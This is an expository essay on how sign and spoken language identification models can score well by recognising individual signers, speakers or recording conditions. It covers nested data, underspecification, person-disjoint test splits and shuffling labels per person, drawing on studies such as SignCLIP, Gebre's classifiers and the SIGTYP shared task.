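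Tonmoy next replaced the 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the emotional tone. With the same audio, accuracy on emotions rose from 22% to 31%, averaged over three runs for each set of captions. Tonmoy concludes that contrastive training encodes an attribute only if the model needs it to tell the right candidate from the wrong ones. The evidence comes from one model, and the gain was only two percentage points on a second test with improvised speech.

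SignCLIP does not quite fit this rule. The language tag would rarely help a model that could recognise every sign, yet SignCLIP identified the language of 99% of clips. This may be because thousands of signs are much harder to recognise than ducks, so the tag remained useful for most of training.

### How speech models differ

Models trained on speech alone have no language labels, and the speaker's voice can directly help them with the training task. Van den Oord and colleagues trained their original model to take part of a recording and pick out the sounds that followed, up to 120 milliseconds ahead, from among other sounds. The correct sounds came from the same voice, so the voice helped rule out sounds from other speakers.

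The model was trained on 100 hours of English speech by 251 people. A simple classifier trained on its embeddings then identified the speaker 97.4% of the time, and another identified which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken 64.6% of the time. For an untrained network, the figures were 1.9% and 27.6%. The model therefore learned to encode the speaker during training, even though this was not an especially easy feature at the outset.

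The choice of wrong candidates affected how much the model learned about speech sounds. When the candidates came only from other recordings, accuracy on speech sounds was 57.3% if those recordings were by a mixture of speakers and 64.6% if they were by the same speaker. This is probably because the model could no longer exclude same-speaker candidates by voice and had to use more of the speech itself. Van den Oord and colleagues do not report speaker identification accuracy for these variants, so it is unclear whether the model also retained less information about the voice.

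*wav2vec 2.0* (2020) describes a widely used model that takes all its wrong candidates from the same utterance as the correct answer. They share its speaker and, unless the speaker switches language, its language, so neither feature distinguishes the correct answer from the wrong ones. This resembles the condition under which Robinson and colleagues prove that training removes a feature. But the model has to fill in hidden stretches of speech from the surrounding sound, and information about the voice can still help it predict how that person will pronounce them. Whether the embeddings retain the speaker's identity therefore has to be measured.

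Models that match speech with text are closest to SignCLIP. If the texts are transcripts, they reveal the language even without a tag, since a Greek transcript is written in Greek. The batch calculation then applies unchanged, and in nested data recognizing the speaker helps as much as knowing the language. If all the captions are in English and have no tags, the speaker's language does not help exclude any of them. Recognizing the speaker could still help in other ways, for instance if one person recorded all the sentences on one topic.

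Supervised language identification does not involve matching content at all. The TidyLang baseline uses a margin loss, which *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* defines for a single clip as

*L* = −ln [ exp(*k* cos(*θ*ᵧ + *m*)) / (exp(*k* cos(*θ*ᵧ + *m*)) + Σ exp(*k* cos *θ*ⱼ)) ].

Here *θ*ᵧ is the angle between the clip's embedding and a learned vector for the correct language, and the sum covers the angles *θ*ⱼ for all the other languages. Multiplying by the scale *k* has the same effect as dividing by the temperature in InfoNCE. The margin *m* makes the task harder by treating the clip as further from its correct language than it is.

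The languages take the place of the texts in InfoNCE. With the challenge's 35 training languages, and ignoring the margin, uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 35 = 3.56 nats. In nested data, where each speaker uses only one language, a perfect speaker lookup would reduce that loss to zero. Unlike in InfoNCE, there would be no other texts in the same language to make the model learn about the speech, so a supervised model could in principle rely entirely on the speaker. If the speakers in Tidy-X used their two to ten languages equally, a lookup would leave a loss of 0.69 to 2.30 nats, which the model could reduce only with other cues.

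The margin loss does not use speaker identity either. *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* suggests that the margin reduces interference from speaker characteristics because it draws clips in the same language closer together. Its experiments do not test this, because they include no comparison with a loss without a margin. They compare two margin losses with the same encoder, which achieved macro accuracies (averages over the languages) of 85.95% and 85.91%.

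## Why the task is ill-defined when each person uses one language

Jiang and colleagues call sign language identification "ill-defined" because a model can learn who signs which language. When each person uses only one language, a model that recognizes the person can get the same score as one that recognizes the language. This is true of any model, for signing or speech, because it comes from how the clips are distributed among the people.

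### Two rules with the same score

Let *S* be the person in a clip and *L* the language. In nested data, each person uses only one language, so *L* = *g*(*S*) for some function *g*. This function is a list of people and their languages: Greek for Eleni and Nikos, British for Ruth and Tom.

A reading rule works out the language from the signing. A lookup rule recognises the person and takes the language from the list. Write *r*(*X*) for the reading rule's answer to a clip *X*, and *p*(*X*) for the person whom the lookup rule recognises. If neither rule makes mistakes, every clip of a person on the list satisfies

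*r*(*X*) = *L* = *g*(*S*) = *g*(*p*(*X*)).

The two rules give the same answer to every clip, so they score the same on recall@1, macro accuracy and any other metric based on their answers. More nested data would not change the equation.

When each person uses only one language, the person's identity determines the language, so *H*(*L* | *S*) = 0, where *L* is the language and *S* is the person. Data nested in this way cannot show what the signing contributes to identifying the language.

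Suppose a Greek team filmed Eleni and Nikos in one studio, and a British team filmed Ruth and Tom in another. The table shows how these signers are labelled by the two rules and by a studio rule, which is based only on where a clip was filmed. It also includes Sofia, a new signer filmed in the Greek studio, and a clip from the same studio in which Eleni, who is bilingual, uses British Sign Language.

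| Clip | Correct language | Reading rule | Lookup rule | Studio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleni signing Greek | Greek | Greek | Greek | Greek |
| Nikos signing Greek | Greek | Greek | Greek | Greek |
| Ruth signing British | British | British | British | British |
| Tom signing British | British | British | British | British |
| Sofia (new) signing Greek | Greek | Greek | Not on the list | Greek |
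| Eleni signing British | British | British | Greek | Greek |

A network that has to choose a language for Sofia and relies on lookup would probably choose the language of the known signer she most resembles. If appearance were unrelated to language, that choice would be right half the time with two equally common languages, and about one time in 41 with SignCLIP's 41 languages.

The reading and lookup rules give different languages only for the clip of Eleni signing British Sign Language. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends using such cases to find out which cue a model has learned. Here, the researcher labels each such clip twice, once by the language in the clip and once by the signer's usual language, and checks which set of labels the model's answers match.

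Real classifiers sometimes misidentify people, but a lookup rule can tolerate many of these mistakes. Mistaking Eleni for Nikos still gives the right language, because the rule lists Greek for both. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, deliberately built a lookup rule using recordings of brain activity from 33 people with depression and 30 without. Each person had one diagnosis, just as each signer in nested data has one language. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the 63 people without giving it any diagnoses, then replaced each predicted identity with that person's diagnosis. This separated the two groups perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.000, where guessing gives 0.5.

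An ordinary classifier trained on the diagnoses also scored 1.000 when the same people appeared in the training and test sets. It scored 0.959 on new people, so the recordings contained something related to depression. The perfect score could have come from learning that signal, recognising the patients, or both. Similarly, SignCLIP's 0.99 could have come from identifying the language, recognising the signers, or both.

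A model can look up a person's label using any feature that identifies that person. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), an exchange about how to test medical classifiers, Saeb and coauthors point out that one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a patient's nose.

### Individuals, shared traits and the language itself

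A model can get the correct label by recognizing the person, by using features that the recordings for a language happen to share, or by recognizing the language itself. The shared features include the people's build, age and sex, as well as the studio and microphone. Testing on new people rules out only the first method. In the table, the studio rule labels Sofia correctly even though she is not in the training data and the rule does not use her signing.

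In the same exchange, Little imagines a medical dataset in which all the healthy participants are younger than the patients. A classifier could then detect age instead of disease, and it would keep working on new participants recruited in the same way. Little worries that everyone would trust the result because the researchers had followed the recommended procedure. A language classifier could likewise detect age instead of language if a Greek team recruited students and a British team recruited pensioners.

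A trait can help predict the language even if not every signer of that language shares it. If 80% of the Greek signers and 20% of the British signers were women, guessing the language from the signer's sex would be right for 80% of new signers. This works only if the imbalance comes from how the teams recruit, because an accidental imbalance among the training signers would not help with new signers drawn at random. The studio is a stronger cue because it can be the same for every clip in a language. If every Greek clip comes from the Greek studio, then *L* is a function of the studio, and the argument about *g*(*S*) applies with the studio in place of the person. Adding new signers from the same studios does not change this.

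Speech has the same problem. Dey and colleagues advise against collecting different languages in different acoustic surroundings, since a classifier may learn to recognise the surroundings. In the training data of Fernandes and Choudhary, 10,441 of the 13,039 hours of Indian English are lectures from a single source. A model could therefore associate the sound of a lecture recording with English, though the data alone do not show that their model does. To avoid adding such a cue themselves, they applied artificial noise, echo and telephone effects with the same probability to every language and every source.

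Dey, Saha and Sahidullah (2021), in *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition*, illustrate how much a test on new speakers can miss. They trained classifiers on each of three collections of Indian speech, using the five languages common to all three, and always tested on speakers absent from training. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Guessing would give 50%. For a classifier trained on one of the collections, the rate averaged 11.80% on new speakers from that collection but 43.34% on a collection of telephone conversations.

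Part of the gap came from the recordings. Subtracting each clip's average from its acoustic features removes the constant effect of a microphone or telephone line. On three-second clips from the remaining collection, which was broadcast news, this lowered the same classifier's error from 46.3% to 30.3%. It made almost no difference on the telephone conversations, whose speakers also used local dialects, so some of that gap may come from the language itself. The experiment shows that the classifier depended on recording conditions, which testing on new speakers from the same collection had not revealed. Those conditions could serve as a shortcut only if they differed between languages within a collection, and the experiment does not establish that they did.

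Nested data can provide some evidence about individual lookup if researchers retrain the model. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) shuffled diagnoses between people while keeping all of each person's recordings under one label. This in effect replaced *g* with an arbitrary list of people and their labels, which a classifier can still learn even though the labels no longer carry information about the disease. With voice recordings of 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, the shuffled labels gave an AUC of about 0.95. The real labels did no better, so the classifier was probably doing little except recognising voices. With data from participants tapping on a phone screen, the real labels did better than nearly all the shuffled ones.

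A similar advantage for the real language labels would show that a model had learned something common to the people recorded for a language, but that could be the studio where they were recorded. Chaibub Neto and colleagues limited the corresponding problem by using only men and matching patients with healthy participants by age and, where possible, education. Researchers could match signers in the same way, but they could not match studios if each language was recorded in a different one.

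### Underspecification and confounded experiments

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on ordinary test data. In one of their examples, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate of roughly *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 with five days. Early case counts cannot distinguish these two cases, although the epidemics later develop differently. In the paper's simulation, two sets of values that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

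The reading and lookup rules are in the same position as those two sets of values. Both rules fit every nested clip but give different answers for a bilingual signer. D'Amour and colleagues trace this kind of failure to a lack of "positivity", the requirement in causal inference that every relevant combination of conditions has some chance of occurring. In nested data, there is no chance of seeing Eleni use British Sign Language.

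Even two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models that get nearly the same test score but behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk. In a study of genetic risk scores, they built 1,000 predictors that did about equally well on British participants. A predictor's performance on British participants was only weakly related to its performance on other participants, with a rank correlation of 0.135. By analogy, two training runs of SignCLIP might both score 0.99 and depend on the signer to different degrees, but nobody has reported such a comparison.

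Which cue a network uses depends partly on how easily it learns each one. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks preferred some cues over others among colour, shape and scale, even when all three predicted the label equally well. It warns that the simplest cue available could be a personal characteristic such as sex or ethnicity.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between getting the best test score and learning the desired ability. Their example of such a conflict is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so a classifier that ignored the marks would have scored lower on the test.

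If each clip contains enough signing to determine the language, a rule that reads the signing and a rule that looks up the signer can both score perfectly, and the task is underspecified. If some clips contain too little, the lookup rule can score higher than the best possible reading rule. For example, a four-second clip might show a single sign that Greek and British Sign Language share. The language can't be determined from that sign, but it can be from the signer's identity, because each signer uses only one language. A team that keeps the highest-scoring model would then be selecting for the shortcut.

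In experimental design, this problem is called confounding. Biologists face it when they measure cells in batches and each batch contains different cell types, because the handling of a batch also affects the measurements. *Flexible experimental designs for valid single-cell RNA-sequencing experiments allowing batch effects correction* (Song, Chan and Wei, 2020) explains that if one batch contains types 1 and 2 and another contains types 3 and 4, no method of analysis can separate the batch effect from the cell-type effect, because different combinations of the two would produce exactly the same data.

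Suppose that a measurement of a clip, such as the average height of the hands, is the sum of a person effect *a* and a language effect *b*. If each person uses only one language, raising *b* for Greek by one unit and lowering *a* by one unit for every Greek signer leaves all the predicted measurements unchanged. The data therefore determine only the sums *a* + *b*. If Eleni signs in both Greek and British Sign Language, subtracting the average of her British clips from that of her Greek clips cancels her person effect and leaves the difference between the languages.

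Only some people need to be bilingual for this to work. Song and colleagues prove that their method can separate the effects even if no batch contains every cell type, as long as overlapping batches form a connected chain. In the simpler calculation with *a* and *b*, where the languages of the clips are already known, 40 bilingual signers could in principle link all 41 of SignCLIP's languages. In practice, more would be needed because measurements are noisy. The calculation also assumes that the difference between two languages is the same for everyone, but someone who learned British Sign Language late may sign it with traces of Greek Sign Language.

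Subtracting the person effect does not solve the problem if the data are nested. According to *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results*, correcting for a fully confounded batch also removes the biological signal. Subtracting everything that distinguishes Eleni, Nikos and the other Greek signers from the British ones would likewise remove the difference between the languages.

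### Is "ill-defined" the right word?

One could reply to Jiang and colleagues that the task is clear and only the benchmark is faulty. Anyone who knew both languages would label the clip of Eleni signing British Sign Language as British, whatever she usually signs. There is a right answer, but the nested test set lacks the clips that would show whether a model can find it. Where people agree on the labels, this reply is correct, and "underspecified" is more exact than "ill-defined". The reply also suggests crossed data as a remedy, which the organisers of the TidyLang Challenge adopted for speech.

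But the reply is less reassuring for a model already trained on nested data. Training uses only the clips and labels, not the researchers' intent, and the clips and labels don't determine which of the rules the model learns. Correcting the benchmark would show what the model had learned, but it wouldn't change the model.

Language labels are sometimes disputed. The Indian census category "Hindi" covers 56 mother tongues, according to Fernandes and Choudhary, and it included Maithili until 2001. Two competent listeners could label the same recording differently, and in such cases it would be fair to call the task ill-defined. Crossed data, in which each person uses several languages, would not solve this problem, because the dispute is about the boundaries between languages rather than the identity of the speakers.

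Another reply is that identity is legitimate evidence. People do not choose a language at random for each sentence, and a listener who recognises a Swedish newsreader will expect Swedish. In the exchange by Little and colleagues, Varoquaux argues that whether a personal characteristic is a confound depends on the question. A system for diagnosing new patients has to work without knowing them, so it should be tested only on new people. A system that follows a known patient over time may use that patient's past, so it should be tested on later measurements of the same person. By this reasoning, an archive may use what it knows about familiar presenters to label new clips of them, but a score offered as evidence that a model can tell 41 languages apart should not depend on recognising people.

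In broadcasts, the language usually changes when the speaker does. In *Exploring Spoken Language Identification Strategies for Automatic Transcription*, Valente, Brugnara and colleagues (2024) compared splitting recordings at pauses with splitting them at speaker changes. A classifier then identified the language of each piece. On about an hour of Swedish television with some English and Danish, splitting at speaker changes reduced the share of time assigned the wrong language from 4.72% to 1.57%. The word error rate of the resulting transcripts fell from 23.1% to 21.2%. In recordings of the European Parliament, where long pauses often separate the speakers, that share barely changed, from 1.75% to 1.61% of the time.

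This supports only a narrow claim, because the system used speakers only to find the boundaries and still classified each piece from its sound. When Valente and colleagues used the speaker's identity to assign the language in preliminary experiments, the results got worse. They also say the method is not meant for people who switch languages themselves. Its success depends on speakers keeping to one language within a turn, a much weaker assumption than one language per person.

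Knowledge about the user can help multilingual people too, if it allows for several languages. *Improving Language Identification for Multilingual Speakers* (Titus, Silovsky and colleagues, 2020) describes a dictation system from Apple that considers only the languages installed on the user's phone. It also uses which one is currently selected and whether the user has just changed it. Adding these two signals raised average accuracy from 92.5% to 97.0%. In terms of the lookup rule, the list has more than one language beside each name, and the speech helps to decide between them.

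A perfect lookup rule that lists only one language per person makes all its errors on people who use more than one. An archive might hold ten clips from each of 100 known signers, of whom 98 use one language and two divide their clips equally between two languages. The lookup rule mislabels ten of the 1,000 clips, so it scores 99%. A reading rule that mislabels 3% of everyone's clips scores 97%. An archivist comparing the scores would choose the lookup rule, and the catalogue would then list none of the bilingual signers' clips under their second language.

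Those two signers might be migrants who have begun to use the language of their new country, or interpreters, who switch between languages for work. Multilingual people are sometimes a larger minority. In the 2011 Indian census, 26% of the population reported a second language, according to Fernandes and Choudhary.

An average can hide large errors of this kind. An early version of Apple's system had an average accuracy of 92.9%, weighted by how many people used each combination of languages. For users who had both Indian English and Hindi written in Latin letters installed, it recognised Indian English only 38% of the time. Titus and colleagues attribute this to accented speech and to the small share of Indian English in the training data, so it is not an example of speaker lookup. They found the problem by examining the worst combinations separately. In *Investigating model performance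 in language identification*, Styles, Chua and colleagues (2023) argue for examining individual recordings too, because a score for the whole collection can conceal systematic errors for some groups of speakers. They use recordings of adults who switch between English and Mandarin while talking to children.

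## Testing on people the model has not met

A model that has memorized which language each person uses cannot apply that memory to people missing from its training data. Researchers can therefore test for individual lookup with a person-disjoint split, in which nobody appears in both the training and test data. The split requires a record of who appears in each clip but no bilingual signers or speakers, so it works with the nested collections that most researchers have.

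### Holding people out

Besides the people in the training and test sets, researchers usually need a third group for the development set, also called the validation set, which they use during training to decide when to stop or which version of the model to keep. If people from the test set also appear in the development set, researchers can end up choosing a version that happens to suit those people. *Isharah-Selfie* (2026), which presents a collection of one-handed signing, uses 11 signers for training, three for development and four for testing. The sentences overlap between the groups, so this split tests a model on new people but not on new content.

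A score based on four people depends heavily on which four they are. In leave-one-person-out testing, researchers train a separate model for each person in the collection, using only other people's clips, and test it on that person's clips. They then average the scores. This tests everyone and leaves most of the data for training, but it can take a long time.

Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, tested three translation systems on German weather forecasts, holding out each of nine signers in turn. Two of the systems needed about a week of training per signer. One system had a BLEU score of 21.44 on the usual split, where the same signers appear in training and testing. Its average over the nine held-out signers was 10.53, with individual scores ranging from 3.59 to 17.30. The abstract gives only the 3.59 for held-out signers, which makes the drop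 look much larger than it was on average. Another system scored 10.07 on the same signer's videos, so the low score was not simply due to that signer being hard to translate.

The average also gives a signer with 47 test videos as much weight as one with 2,191. In the exchange by Little and colleagues, both Little and Varoquaux warn that leaving out one person at a time gives unstable estimates. Varoquaux recommends repeated splits with larger test sets, typically 10% to 20% of the data. For language identification, that would mean holding out several people at once who together cover every language.

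### British and Greek signers

Gebre (2015), in *Machine Learning for Gesture Recognition from Videos*, tested a classifier of British and Greek Sign Language on signers from its training data and on new ones. The experiment, first published with Wittenburg and Heskes in 2013, used 395 clips of nine British and ten Greek signers. The clips came from the Dicta-Sign corpus, for which signers in several countries carried out the same tasks.

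The classifier finds skin-coloured regions in each frame and represents them with 207 numbers. Seven describe the overall shape and arrangement of the regions, 100 indicate which cells of a grid around the face contain skin, and 100 indicate which cells have changed since the previous frame. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, estimates the probability of each language in each frame. The classifier then combines these estimates over a 60-second clip.

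The results in the table are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of clips the classifier labels Greek that are Greek) with recall (the share of Greek clips it labels Greek). Guessing would give about 50%.

| | Random split of clips | Person-disjoint split |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training clips | 197 | 248 |
| Test clips | 198 | 147 |
| F1, British | 95% | 74% |
| F1, Greek | 95% | 81% |
| F1, average | 95% | 78% |

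The person-disjoint split, with 11 signers for training and eight others for testing, was meant to answer Gebre's question of whether the system was identifying people. Gebre concludes from the 78% that the classifier does more than recognise signers. That is right for individual signers, because the classifier could not have learned to recognise any of the eight test signers from the training data.

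The cause of the 17-point drop is harder to determine. The second classifier had more training clips, so a shortage of clips did not cause it. But those clips showed 11 people instead of 19, so the classifier had less opportunity to learn how much signers of one language differ from each other. The 78% also comes from a single split of the signers. The eight test signers supplied an average of about 18 clips each, so getting one more person entirely wrong would have lowered the score by roughly 12 points.

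The classifier did well above chance on new signers, and a difference between the languages could plausibly explain why. *Detecting and Identifying Sign Languages through Visual Features* (Monteiro, Mathew and colleagues, 2016) points out that British signers spell words with both hands, mostly in front of the body, whereas the Greek manual alphabet needs only one hand. A classifier that records where skin appears could pick up this difference.

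The classifier could also pick up physical differences between the two groups of signers. Gebre considered the two sets of videos technically similar but accepted that the signers' bodies might differ, and looked for clues in the features the random forest relied on most. The top two were grid cells that Gebre places above the head and slightly to the left. Most of the shape features were also in the top ten, but none of the movement features were. A raised hand would put skin in those two cells, but a high forehead might too, so the ranking does not show whether the classifier was detecting signing or physical differences between the signers.

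Monteiro and colleagues used the same corpus to distinguish British from French Sign Language and reported an F1 of 98%. They split 128 videos into random halves 1,000 times and do not describe keeping each signer's videos in the same half, so most signers probably appeared in both. They compare their result with Gebre's 95% and do not mention the 78%. The British videos also had a lower resolution than the French ones, but the features measure how movement is distributed around the face and should not depend on scale. The F1 was 70% on American and British videos from sharing sites. That experiment changed the signers, the setting and one of the languages, so we cannot tell from the lower score how much familiar signers had helped in the first experiment.

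### Shuffling the labels

Gebre ran another check on the British and Greek data, giving each clip a random label before training on half the clips and testing on the rest. The F1 averaged about 50%, and Gebre concludes from this that the classifier was not picking up "any random pattern". This check can expose some mistakes, such as a program that leaks the test labels into training, but it cannot detect signer recognition.

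The table illustrates this with the four invented signers, who have 20 clips each. Shuffling labels per clip gives every signer a mixture of labels, while shuffling per person swaps labels between signers but keeps the same label on all of a signer's clips.

| Signer | Real labels | Shuffled per clip | Shuffled per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleni | 20 Greek | 11 Greek, 9 British | 20 British |
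| Nikos | 20 Greek | 8 Greek, 12 British | 20 Greek |
| Ruth | 20 British | 10 Greek, 10 British | 20 Greek |
| Tom | 20 British | 11 Greek, 9 British | 20 British |

If the labels were shuffled clip by clip, about half of Eleni's training clips would be labelled Greek and half British. Recognising her in a test clip would not help to predict its label, so a classifier that recognised her perfectly would score about 50%, the same as one that could not recognise anybody.

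After the per-person shuffle, all of Eleni's clips are labelled British. A classifier that recognises her can learn this label from her training clips and apply it to her test clips. Recognising Greek Sign Language does not help, because half of the Greek signing now has the wrong label. If the classifier still scores well above 50%, it must be using something about the individual signers or their recordings.

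Chaibub Neto and colleagues turned this into a procedure for the medical data described earlier. They divide the recordings at random into training and test sets, so that nearly everyone appears in both. They shuffle the diagnoses between people, keeping one label per person, then train a classifier on the shuffled labels and score it against the shuffled labels in the test set. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of scores that a classifier can achieve by recognising people alone, which they compare with the score for the real labels. With voice recordings, the shuffled scores tended to be lower for 42 or 240 people than for 22, since it is harder to tell more people apart.

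*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) adds a baseline that repeats the test after shuffling the measurements record by record, which breaks their connection with both the person and the diagnosis. Gebre's per-clip shuffle does much the same thing. It measures what a classifier scores when neither the signer nor the language can help, which gives a floor for the score under the per-person shuffle.

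Classifiers can recognise people from their movement alone. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes classifiers that identified, with perfect accuracy, which child had produced a movement recording. Shuffling the diagnoses per child confirmed that recognising the children had inflated the accuracy of diagnosis. Signing is also movement, so classifiers might recognise signers in the same way, although one that works on single frames or pairs of frames, like Gebre's, would capture less of a person's rhythm.

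The procedure requires each person to have only one label, which is true of nested language data. It also requires retraining, which is quick with a random forest but takes a lot of compute with a model like SignCLIP. Even a few shuffles, though, would show whether the average score was far above chance. The result shows only that a classifier can solve the task by recognising people when nothing else predicts the labels. With the real labels, the same classifier might rely mostly on the language. Gebre does not report a per-person shuffle, so it is unknown how well that classifier could have done by recognising its 19 signers.

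### Six sign languages

Gebre and colleagues (2014) tested their classifier only on new signers, leaving each of their 30 signers out of training in turn. The languages were British, Danish, French Belgian, Flemish, Greek and Dutch Sign Language. The best accuracy was 84%, compared with 17% for guessing, and the classifier could not have reached this by recognising individuals.

The 84% is the highest of 126 results from different combinations of features, classifiers and clip lengths. The lowest was 64%, which is still far above chance. Picking the best combination by its score on the test signers makes the 84% somewhat optimistic.

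A bigger difficulty is that the videos did not all share a source. The British and Greek ones were from Dicta-Sign, and the thesis states that those for the other languages "came from different sources". The researchers subtracted the background using a small patch from the top left corner of the first frame as the sample. This removes a plain wall. They also converted the videos to greyscale and reduced them to the same height, but differences in lighting, camera angle and sharpness can remain.

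The results for different clip lengths give some reason to suspect that such differences mattered. The best accuracy was 84.0% with four frames, which cover about half a second, and 83.0% with a single frame, which contains no movement and at most one handshape per hand. By comparison, Gebre's earlier classifier needed about ten seconds of signing, or roughly 25 signs, to reach an F1 of 90%, even though it was tested on signers from its training data. The later classifier may have had better features, since it learned them from the videos, whereas Gebre designed the earlier ones by hand. But it could also have used anything about the picture that stayed the same throughout a language's recordings.

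The errors are further, though weak, evidence that the classifiers relied partly on the recordings. Averaged over all the combinations, the classifiers labelled 92% of the Danish clips correctly but only 56% of the British ones. They labelled 24% of the British clips as Greek, the most frequent confusion between any two languages. The British and Greek clips came from the same corpus, so a classifier that relied partly on the recordings would be expected to confuse them. However, the classifiers also labelled 18% of the Flemish clips as Greek, and only 6% of the Greek clips as British. Gebre and colleagues do not report a test that separates the languages from their sources, such as one with videos of the same language from two collections.

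### Sixteen spoken languages

*SIGTYP 2021 Shared Task* (Salesky, Abdullah and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which the training and test clips came from different collections. Entrants had to identify 16 spoken languages and had 4,000 training clips for each, all between three and seven seconds long. The training clips were Bible readings, mostly by one speaker per language, typically a man. The test clips included none of these speakers and came from sources such as Common Voice, radio news and recordings volunteers made on portable devices.

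The organisers' baseline, a convolutional neural network, had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.96 on Bible clips held out of training, but 0.12 on the competition's test clips. Its test accuracy was 13.7%, about twice the 6.3% expected from guessing. One of the three competing systems had an F1 of 0.99 on its training data, but its test accuracy was 6.3%, the same as guessing.

With one reader per language, a network can reach 0.96 by learning to distinguish 16 voices. The drop to 0.12 is what one would expect if the baseline had done that, but the microphone, room, background noise and style of speech changed along with the speaker. Dey and colleagues measured large differences in average spectrum and noise level between their three collections of Indian speech, and either kind of difference could cause a classifier to make errors even if the speakers stayed the same. The evidence supports nothing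 more specific than the organisers' description of the result as a failure to generalise "across domains and/or speakers".

The winning system, from Leipzig University, was 53% accurate. Its developers had added 60% of the validation clips to the training data. Those clips came from the same collections as the test clips but from different speakers, so they added many more voices as well as the kinds of recording used in the test. The scores do not show which helped more.

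The recordings may have helped systems identify at least one language. Iban, a language of Borneo, was the only one whose test clips came from radio news. The winning system had an F1 of 0.97 on Iban, far above its score on any other language, and the other system that trained on validation clips also did best on Iban. The baseline, which had no radio news in its training data, scored 0.02. A system could have learned to label anything that sounded like a news broadcast as Iban. Iban may also be easy to tell from the other 15 languages. The organisers do not test either explanation.

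Comparisons within one collection better show the speaker's effect on accuracy. Fernandes and Choudhary cite a result for 12 Indian languages in the IndicSUPERB collection, where language identification was 98.2% accurate for speakers who had appeared in training and 90.8% accurate for new ones. Errors were about five times as frequent with new speakers.

In *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, He and Beigi (2026) tested classifiers on new speakers from the same collection and on other collections. The classifiers identified the first language of people speaking English, using a collection with four speakers for each of six first languages. A classifier trained on all 24 speakers was right every time. When they trained on three speakers per language and tested on the fourth, accuracy averaged 81%. A reproduction of the first classifier fell to 45% on other collections, where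 both the speakers and the recordings were new. If the SIGTYP competition followed the same pattern, new speakers would account for only part of its drop. But He and Beigi had three or four training speakers per class, whereas most of the SIGTYP languages had only one, which should make it much harder to generalize to new speakers.

### What a drop in accuracy measures

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) train a network to recognise the 38 hand signs of the Bangla manual alphabet in photographs. Its accuracy was 96.37% when the same signers could appear in training and testing. When they retrained it on 30 of their 36 signers and tested it on the other six, its accuracy was 85.18%. They write that the 11.19-point gap "isolates the effect of signer overlap" and attribute about a ninth of the original accuracy to recognising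 familiar signers.

The comparison does not isolate that effect, because the two test sets also contain different photographs, 1,103 in one and 1,417 in the other. The second set shows only six people, who may have been unusually hard or easy for the network. Ahmed and Syfullah trained the original network five times from different random starting points, and its accuracy varied by only about half a point around the average, but they tried only one choice of held-out signers. They also used photographs of the same six people to choose which version of the network to keep, which may have raised the 85.18% result.

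The second network also did worse on its training photographs, with 92.19% accuracy compared with 98.56% for the first. Ahmed and Syfullah take the small difference between 92.19% and 85.18% as evidence that the network had not simply overfitted to its 30 training signers. But a network that fits familiar signers less well will probably do worse on new ones too, so part of the 11 points may be unrelated to who was in the test.

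More basically, the gap does not measure the kind of shortcut suspected in language identification. The network had to name hand signs, and each signer made many different ones, so recognising the signer did not reveal the answer. It would reveal the answer in language identification if each signer used only one language. Having seen a person's hands before could still help the network, for instance by showing how far that person bends a finger for a particular letter, but it would do so by making the network read the sign more accurately, not by letting it ignore the sign.

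Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, show that a classifier can do worse on new people even when a person's identity doesn't reveal the label. They trained classifiers to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from a phone's motion sensors. All 30 people in the data did all six, so recognising the person gave no clue to the activity. The error rate was about 2% when the same people appeared in training and testing. On new people, it was 27% with data from only two people and fell to about 7% as the number of people in training grew. People walk and sit in different ways, and a classifier needs many examples to allow for that.

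A language classifier can have difficulty with new signers whether or not it uses a shortcut. Little argues that holding out people can make a classifier underfit, because an important part of the pattern may occur only in the people who were removed. Suppose Ruth is the only left-handed British signer in a collection. If she is in the test set, the classifier has no examples of left-handed British signing to learn from, and it may get her clips wrong even if it identifies the language of right-handed signers entirely from their signing. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of underfitting in their own data, but argue that it could not explain the whole gap, because their classifiers did so well on labels shuffled per person.

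In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained depression classifiers on two sets of 5,117 speech clips and tested them on the same 714 clips from 38 people. The first training set contained only clips of other people. For the second, the researchers replaced 714 of those clips with further clips of the 38 people in the test. One model was right 97.65% of the time when trained on the set that included the test speakers and 58.74% of the time when trained on the set that didn't. Always answering "not depressed" would be right for 70% of the people in the whole collection, so the model seems to have learned very little that applied to new people.

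Here the drop cannot come from harder test clips or a smaller training set. Each person had only one label, as in nested language data, so a classifier could recognise the person and look up the label. But each person gave only one interview, so clips of a familiar voice also came from a familiar recording session, and the classifier might have recognised the room or the microphone instead of the voice. A language study with this design would need at least two sessions per person, one for training and one for testing. Training the same classifier on labels shuffled per person would then show how well it could do by lookup alone.

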